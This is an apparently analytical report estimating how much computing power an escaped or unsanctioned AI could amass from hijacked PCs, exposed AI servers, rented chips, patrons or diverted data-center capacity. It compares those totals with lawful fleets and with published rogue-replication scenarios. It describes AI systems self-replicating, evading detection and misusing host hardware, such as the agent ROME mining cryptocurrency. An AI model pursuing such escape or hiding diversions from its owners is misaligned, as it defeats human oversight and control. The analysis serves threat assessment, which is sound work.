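| 0 | 1.60 | 2.65 | 1.05 | no |
| 1 | 1.90 | 3.20 | 1.30 | no |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.75 | 1.55 | no |
| 3 | 2.50 | 4.30 | 1.80 | yes |
| 4 | 2.80 | 4.85 | 2.05 | yes |

After three years the pool can do the dangerous task without any new chips, but its lag behind the frontier has grown from 1.9 years to 3.3 years, measured at the frontier's rate of progress.

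The date is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress alone adds 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the pool could need anywhere from less than two years to nine. Even the highest rate is slightly below the frontier's central rate of 0.55, so the pool would also have to grow to keep up with the frontier. Sales of new AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold per year, according to Epoch AI.

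If the victims have no working defense, a pool of unsanctioned computing power becomes dangerous once it is large enough to provide a harmful capability, however capable other models are by then. The gap between the pool's models and the best models matters more in a long contest with defenders, as does total computing power. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large owners of computing power could use their better models to detect and block attacks by weaker ones.

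They see two limits to this defense. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. As others approach the ceiling, leaders lose their advantage in skill on these tasks, although leaders can still run many more copies of their models. Other tasks may favor the attacker. For example, even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

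### The cost of longer reasoning

A small model can often make up for its size by writing out more steps before it answers, which moves some of the computing from training to use. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But the smaller model cost more to use because its answers took many more tokens.

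The smaller model might still be faster on a home machine. It reads only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, or 1.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, while the older, larger model reads all 36 GB. A desktop PC with 90 GB per second of memory bandwidth could generate up to 60 tokens per second with the smaller model and 2.5 with the older one. The smaller model loses this advantage if it needs 24 times as many tokens for the same task. Long chains of reasoning also take up memory, which is scarce on most consumer cards.

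MIRI's rates leave out the computing power needed to run a model, because the study counts only training compute and takes each model's score at its highest reasoning effort. Gundlach and colleagues, whom the MIRI study cites, found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold per year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed only about 3-fold per year to better methods. For a pool that runs models without training them, 3-fold is probably a better guide than 20-fold or 60-fold.

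### Small models learn from large ones

Distillation can reduce the computing power needed to train a small model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. That 3% does not include the compute used to train the larger model, which has to be trained first.

Recent models for gaming cards depend on larger ones in the same way. Qwen2.5 32B scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's data. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a version that it had trained further on the output of its much larger R1 model. This version scored 41, with the same number of weights and the same memory requirement.

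The lag of 6 to 12 months therefore depends partly on what leading developers allow. If they stopped releasing weights and limited access to their models' output, small models would probably improve more slowly. The MIRI study mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude, so such restrictions already exist between competitors. These restrictions would not make models that people have already downloaded less capable.

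### Can small models do long tasks?

Most benchmarks consist of short questions, but an unsanctioned system would have to work for hours or days without help. Direct evidence on small models is thin. Ho and colleagues offer an indirect link, by comparing their capability scores with the length of the tasks that models can complete. They measure length by the time a person would need:

task length in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

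This gives about 45 minutes for o1, at 2.28, and about three hours for GPT-5. If the best model that could run on a gaming card in July 2025 was as capable as o1, it could handle tasks about a quarter as long as those GPT-5 could handle a week or so later. A lag of eight months therefore makes a large difference to what a model can do on its own.

Even this estimate may overstate what small models can do, because the formula is based mainly on leading models, and tuning a model for short tests does not necessarily help it with long tasks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model, did worse on a test of real software repairs than expected from its overall score. Ho and colleagues think this reflects what each developer chooses to emphasize, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of model size.

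Small differences in reliability also grow over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. At 99.9% the chance is 90%. Several copies of a small model in a pool could check one another's work with little communication between machines, but every check uses tokens that could have been used for other work.

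## How do the pools add up against hyperscale data centers?

An unsanctioned AI system that drew on every source would probably have around 650 H100e, or roughly 0.001% of the world's AI chips in late 2026. This assumes that it captured machines about as well as successful cryptojackers do and could spend $10 million a year renting computing power. The estimate ranges from about 30 to 70,000 H100e, mainly because nobody knows how much money such a system would have.

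### Filling in the formula

The estimate assumes that the system runs a separate copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the small Alibaba model, on each machine. The model takes about 15 GB at 4 bits per weight, and 32,000 tokens of context add about 3 GB. Both therefore fit together on a graphics card with 24 GB, or in the main memory of a PC with 32 GB.

The table gives low, central and high values for each input. Values marked M are measured or come from manufacturers' specifications, those marked I are inferred from measurements, and those marked A are assumptions.

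| Input | Gaming cards | Other hacked PCs | Hijacked AI servers | Rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | 150 / 220 / 300 million (I) | 2 billion (I) | 3,000 / 20,000 / 230,000 (I) | 160,000 / 280,000 / 400,000 (I) |
| Capture share | 0.01 / 0.1 / 1% (I) | 0.01 / 0.1 / 1% (I) | 10 (A) / 16 (M) / 30% (A) | 0.02 / 0.16 / 12% (A) |
| Share online | 15 / 25 / 60% (A) | 15 / 25 / 60% (A) | 60 / 80 / 95% (A) | 90 / 95 / 99% (A) |
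| Share with enough memory | 2 / 2.7 / 4% (I) | 5 / 10 / 20% (A) | 10 / 30 / 50% (A) | 100% (M) |
| H100e per device | 0.12 / 0.14 / 0.18 (I) | 0.001 (I) | 0.16 / 0.20 / 0.32 (I) | 1 (M) |
| Efficiency | 30 / 50 / 90% (A) | 30 / 50 / 90% (A) | 40 (A) / 60 (M) / 90% (A) | 100% (A) |
| **Usable H100e** | **2 / 100 / 12,000** | **0.5 / 25 / 2,200** | **1 / 90 / 9,400** | **26 / 430 / 46,000** |

The four pools add up to about 30 H100e in the low case, 650 in the central case and 70,000 in the high case.

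The capture share for home machines is based on past malware. If an intruder captures 0.1% of PCs and a quarter of those are on at any time, 0.025% of all PCs are captured and running, which is near the top of the range for cryptojacking. The high value, 1%, is the share Conficker captured. The efficiency figure accounts for any speed the intruder gives up to avoid notice.

The high count for hijacked servers, 230,000, includes decoys, and the central count is only a rough inference from the rise in exposed Ray servers. The 16% is the success rate of the attacker who broke into ComfyUI servers.

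For rented chips, the capture share depends on how much the system can spend. The low case assumes spending of $1 million a year at a rental price of $4 per hour, and the central case assumes $10 million at $2.50. The high case assumes $814 million at $2, which is as much as ransomware victims worldwide paid in 2024.

Phones, game consoles, TV boxes and routers count as zero because nearly all of them have too little memory for this model. Macs are in the column for other PCs, which undervalues the faster Macs.

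The low and high totals are both unlikely. For example, if the errors in the gaming-card column are independent, its high value drops from about 12,000 to about 1,400 H100e.

### Removing double counting

A hacked gaming PC is both a consumer device and part of a botnet, so it could be counted twice. To avoid this, the table lists it under gaming cards if its card has at least 24 GB of memory, and otherwise under other PCs. Only about 0.3% of PCs have such a card, so this correction changes the total by less than 1 H100e.

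Card marketplaces also rent out consumer hardware, perhaps 10,000 H100e. The table's rented column excludes these cards because they are already counted among the 220 million. A hijacked cluster may consist of rented cloud machines, but a chip that one customer is renting isn't available to another, so the hijacked and rented columns hardly overlap.

If the system used its hacked PCs to mine cryptocurrency for rent money, they would have little capacity left to run the model.

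The rented and hijacked chips are part of the world stock, so lawful users lose any computing power the system gains from them. Epoch AI's count does not include the home machines. Adjusting for either fact would not matter at 650 H100e.

### Comparison with lawful computing power

| Compared with | H100e | Central estimate (650) | High estimate (70,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, late 2026 (extrapolated) | 50 million | 0.001% | 0.14% |
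| World stock, end of 2025 | 20 million | 0.003% | 0.35% |
| OpenAI's fleet, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 0.04% | 4% |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.11 million | 0.06% | 6% |

Even the high estimate is a small fraction of OpenAI's 2025 fleet. One percent of that fleet would be about 17,000 H100e, or 27 times the central estimate. OpenAI used about half of its computing power that year to serve customers and half for research and training. The fleet has probably grown a lot since it was measured. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

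The gap is probably wider for long agentic tasks, where memory matters more. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports, using Epoch AI's data, that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 50% of the world's rated computing power in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for agentic work. A pool of home machines, old A100s and rented H100s contains few Blackwell chips. The next generation, Vera Rubin, should be about 2.2 times as fast as Blackwell per chip on agentic work.

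### How many copies could run?

The number of copies, meaning tasks in progress, depends more on memory than on H100e. Copies on the same chip can share one set of weights, but each needs its own 3 GB record.

| Pool | Machines running at once | Copies per machine | Total copies | Tokens per second, per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | 1,500 | 2 | 3,000 | 50 |
| Other hacked PCs | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 10 |
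| Hijacked AI servers | 770 | 10 | 7,700 | 10 |
| Rented H100s | 430 | 20 | 8,600 | 45 |

The central estimate is therefore equivalent to about 70,000 copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The speeds are upper limits calculated from memory bandwidth with a full record, so real software might reach half of them.

Most of the copies would run on ordinary PCs, which supply only 4% of the H100e and would be slow. A PC would need well over six minutes to read a 32,000-token prompt, while an H100 would need a second or two. The rented chips would run an eighth of the copies but produce about a third of the text.

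By the same calculation, OpenAI's 2025 fleet could run about 35 million copies of the same model, 500 times as many. OpenAI would have no reason to use such a small model, and its own models are much more capable.

A very large model reverses the ranking of the pools. A model with 10 trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, would take up 10 terabytes and fill about 20 servers with eight H100s each. The rented chips in the central estimate could hold two copies of the model, and the hacked PCs would be useless for it. Each copy could still serve many tasks at once. If the servers exchanged data at 1 GB per second and each token required 32 kilobytes of traffic, the links would allow up to 30,000 tokens per second.

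### Which input matters most?

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget for rent | $1 million to $814 million | 260 to 36,000 |
| Capture share of home machines | 0.01% to 1% | 540 to 1,800 |
| Number of exposed AI servers | 3,000 to 230,000 | 580 to 1,600 |
| Rental price per H100e-hour | $4.00 to $1.22 | 490 to 1,100 |
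| Time that home machines are online | 15% to 60% | 600 to 840 |
| Share of cards with at least 24 GB | 2% to 4% | 630 to 710 |

Money matters far more than any other input, and it also has the least evidence behind it. Past botnets and cryptocurrency mining help to estimate how many machines an intruder could capture, but are little help in estimating how much money an AI system could earn or steal.

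The result is similar if the total is measured in copies of the small model. Capturing 1% of home machines would raise it from 70,000 to about 550,000 copies, and a budget of $814 million would raise it to about 770,000.

Renting could also become harder and more expensive. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If so, cloud companies will have fewer idle chips and can charge more for them, and new customers will find it even harder to get the lowest price in the table, which comes from Tencent's large long-term deal.

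### Published scenarios and forecasts

Several people have tried to estimate how large a population of unsanctioned AIs could become. The most detailed count is in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier story about rapid AI progress. The table converts the scenario's numbers, and three suggestions from online AI safety discussions, into H100e.

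| Scenario or suggestion | Published number | H100e needed | Share of late-2026 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking model of about 2030 | 2,500 copies | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| Least secure servers | 0.1% of servers | up to 50,000 | up to 0.1% |
| Rogue Replication Timeline, November 2026 | 100,000 copies | 5,000 to 750,000 | 0.01% to 1.5% |
| Rogue Replication Timeline, early 2027 | 1 million copies | 50,000 to 7.5 million | 0.1% to 15% |
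| Limit on persistent AIs | under 5% of graphics processors | under 2.5 million | under 5% |

**A hacking model of about 2030.** This scenario concerns an imaginary model, GPT2030++, with superhuman hacking skills. Each token takes at most 10¹⁴ operations, and a copy working at human speed produces about four tokens per second:

10¹⁸ FLOP/s ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy) = 2,500 copies

About 1,000 H100s nominally have that speed. The scenario assumes that the largest data centers are too well guarded, so the model breaks into a smaller one and takes about 30% of a cluster of 3,500 H100s. With 2,600 copies, it could do 50 years of human work in a week. The author estimates a 3% to 20% probability that something like this will be possible, and a lower probability that it will happen.

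The central estimate of 650 H100e is close to this, but the scenario covers only arithmetic. If the model uses all its weights for each token, 10¹⁴ operations imply 50 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, these would take up 25 terabytes, the memory of more than 300 H100s. A cluster of 1,000 could hold three sets of weights, leaving only about 2 GB for each copy's record, which might be just enough.

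The scenario's alternative is a botnet, which would need 10²¹ FLOP/s because computer engineers whom the author consulted expected scattered home machines to be about 1,000 times less efficient. Ten million captured machines would provide 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the target, if 30% of them had chips that perform 30 trillion operations per second. The author suggests that a larger botnet or smaller copies of the model might close the gap, but considers the data-center version more likely.

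Agent-2, a model in *AI 2027*, is too large for home computers. One discussion of it suggested that an escaped Agent-2 might hack only the least secure 0.1% of suitable servers to try to avoid notice. In the story, its developer has about 15% of the world's AI computing power and could run about a million copies. Given the world's late-2026 stock, that works out to 7.5 H100 equivalents per copy, or roughly one server with eight H100s.

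If those servers were average, they would contain 50,000 H100e and run about 6,700 copies. They probably would not be average, because the hyperscalers, which own 71% of the stock by Epoch AI's count, presumably have better security than most. If the weakest servers were all in the fifth of the stock without clearly identified owners, and the system took 0.1% of that fifth, it would have 10,000 H100e, close to the high estimate of 9,400 for hijacked servers.

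"The Rogue Replication Timeline" describes a scenario in which a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026, and people deliberately set copies loose with some starting money. By November, 70% of the copies are trying to earn money, and 20% are engaged in cyberwarfare with government backing. The rest have other goals, and 3% of all copies want to cause destruction. In early 2027, stolen copies of the more capable Agent-2 replace most of them. In the scenario, Agent-2 is too large for its population to exceed a few million.

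The numbers are more plausible for small models than for large ones. If 20 copies share an H100, as with Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100,000 copies need 5,000 H100e, which would cost about $110 million a year to rent. If each copy needs 7.5 H100e, renting enough for 100,000 copies would cost about $16 billion a year, or 20 times the world's ransomware payments. It would also take more chips than neoclouds probably have available for new customers. A million copies of Agent-2 in early 2027 would take about 15% of the late-2026 stock, which is very hard to reconcile with the evidence on rented and hijacked machines.

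It is now November 2026, and the publicly documented incidents involve hundreds of agents rather than 100,000. Someone would probably have noticed 100,000 copies earning money and attacking infrastructure, though well-hidden copies might escape notice.

Another participant in these discussions argues that AIs about as capable as people could be hard to eliminate even if the world tried. This assumes that the AIs have money, can recruit human helpers and are divided into dozens or hundreds of independent groups. The participant does not claim that they could get 5% of all graphics processors or compete with a large lawful company. The AIs' position would also get worse over time, because governments and companies would handle new chips more carefully.

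The 5% limit is a round number with no calculation behind it. It equals 2.5 million H100e in late 2026, which is 36 times the high combined estimate and more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The combined estimate therefore supports the argument that unsanctioned AIs would stay below the limit, and suggests that the limit could be much lower.

Critics reply that payments for computing power are relatively easy to stop, and that an AI operation becomes easier to detect as it grows. This is a good argument about an operation using millions of H100e, but a weaker one about an operation using a few eight-processor servers, which many small companies rent.

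Segerie (2024) reaches a more worried conclusion in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. If a copy of an AI can earn more per hour than its processor costs, it can pay for another copy, and the number of copies will grow exponentially for a while. Segerie expects this growth to level off but thinks the AI would be very hard to eradicate, because it could spread again from a single surviving copy.

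His example uses a processor that costs $1 an hour. If 20 copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B shared an H100 costing $2.50 an hour, each copy would need to earn only about 12 cents an hour, or $3 a day. Nobody has shown that such a small model can earn that much reliably without help. But a population that only has to survive needs very few chips, so a comparison with hyperscale data centers can't rule it out.

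### Are past criminals a poor guide to a capable AI?

The capture shares are based on what human criminals have achieved, and an AI system with better hacking skills might capture much more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users. The attacks exploited flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users, so each would have worked only for a limited time.

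Copying can also be fast under ideal conditions. Live in the Future describes a test by the research group Palisade, which told AI agents to break into machines and copy themselves. Palisade extrapolated from the results that Claude Opus 4.6 could make 13,000 copies within twelve hours, which it calls an upper bound rather than a forecast. The target machines all had suitable graphics processors, and nothing in the test detected or blocked intruders.

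But even perfect hacking cannot add memory to a gaming PC. Suppose an attacker captured the computer of every Firefox user. If these computers were typical, 0.3% of them would have a graphics card with at least 24 GB:

200 million × 0.3% × 0.14 H100e ≈ 84,000 H100e

If a quarter of them were switched on, they would provide about 21,000 H100e, or 0.04% of the late-2026 stock. All the world's consumer cards with that much memory total about 0.9 million H100e, less than Colossus 2. This limit is based on the hardware people own, not on past crime.

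The objection is stronger for small models on ordinary PCs. If 10% of those 200 million computers had enough memory and a quarter of those were on, they could run 5 million slow copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B. That is a seventh as many as OpenAI's 2025 fleet could run, but they would produce only about 3% as much text. Past botnets are therefore a weak basis for estimating an upper limit on the number of copies of small models, and a somewhat better one for estimating a limit on total computing power.

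Such an attack would be hard to hide, according to O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, because it would send 100 GB through a company's network for every newly hacked machine. This argument is convincing for large models in well-monitored networks, but less so for a 15 GB model on a home connection, where people download larger video games.

### What if an owner hands over the computing power?

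A government, company or wealthy sympathizer might let an unsanctioned system use its chips. The system would have the hardware owner's permission but might still be running illegally or without its developer's permission, for example if someone had stolen its weights. The Rogue Replication Timeline assumes that a fifth of its AIs start with state resources.

One patron could easily exceed the combined estimate. Even INF Tech, a start-up, had access to about 5,800 H100e in Indonesia, nine times the estimate's central value. What a patron might give away is limited only by what it owns or can rent, so the history of botnets can't be used to set an upper bound.

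However, a patron's data center has an address, a power supply and managers whom others can pressure. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power tracked since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so two governments have authority over most of the hardware anyone could donate. Their authority would help against a company or an individual, but not if one of the two governments is the patron. The contest would then be between states, and the patron's whole stock of chips would be relevant.

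### What about misuse inside a large data center?

The estimate covers machines outside the largest data centers, but an AI system might misuse the hardware it already runs on, as the agent ROME did on a small scale when it mined cryptocurrency. A thousandth of Colossus 2's computing power is about 1,100 H100e, more than the central estimate for all four outside pools combined. Those chips would also have fast links between them and far more memory than home computers.

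People who doubt that escaped AIs are a major threat worry more about untrustworthy models that companies deploy on purpose, because those models would get large amounts of computing power and sensitive work without having to hide from everyone.

Owners have much more control over their own data centers. They can see which jobs are running, check whether they authorized them, and cut the power. A 10% diversion would be hard to overlook for long.

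A diversion of 0.1% might be smaller than the normal variation in a data center's workload. If the model manages the jobs or writes the monitoring software, the owner's records may also be unreliable. Once the owner finds the diversion, though, they can stop every copy in the building with one decision, whereas the outside pools in the central estimate would be spread over more than 50,000 machines with different owners.
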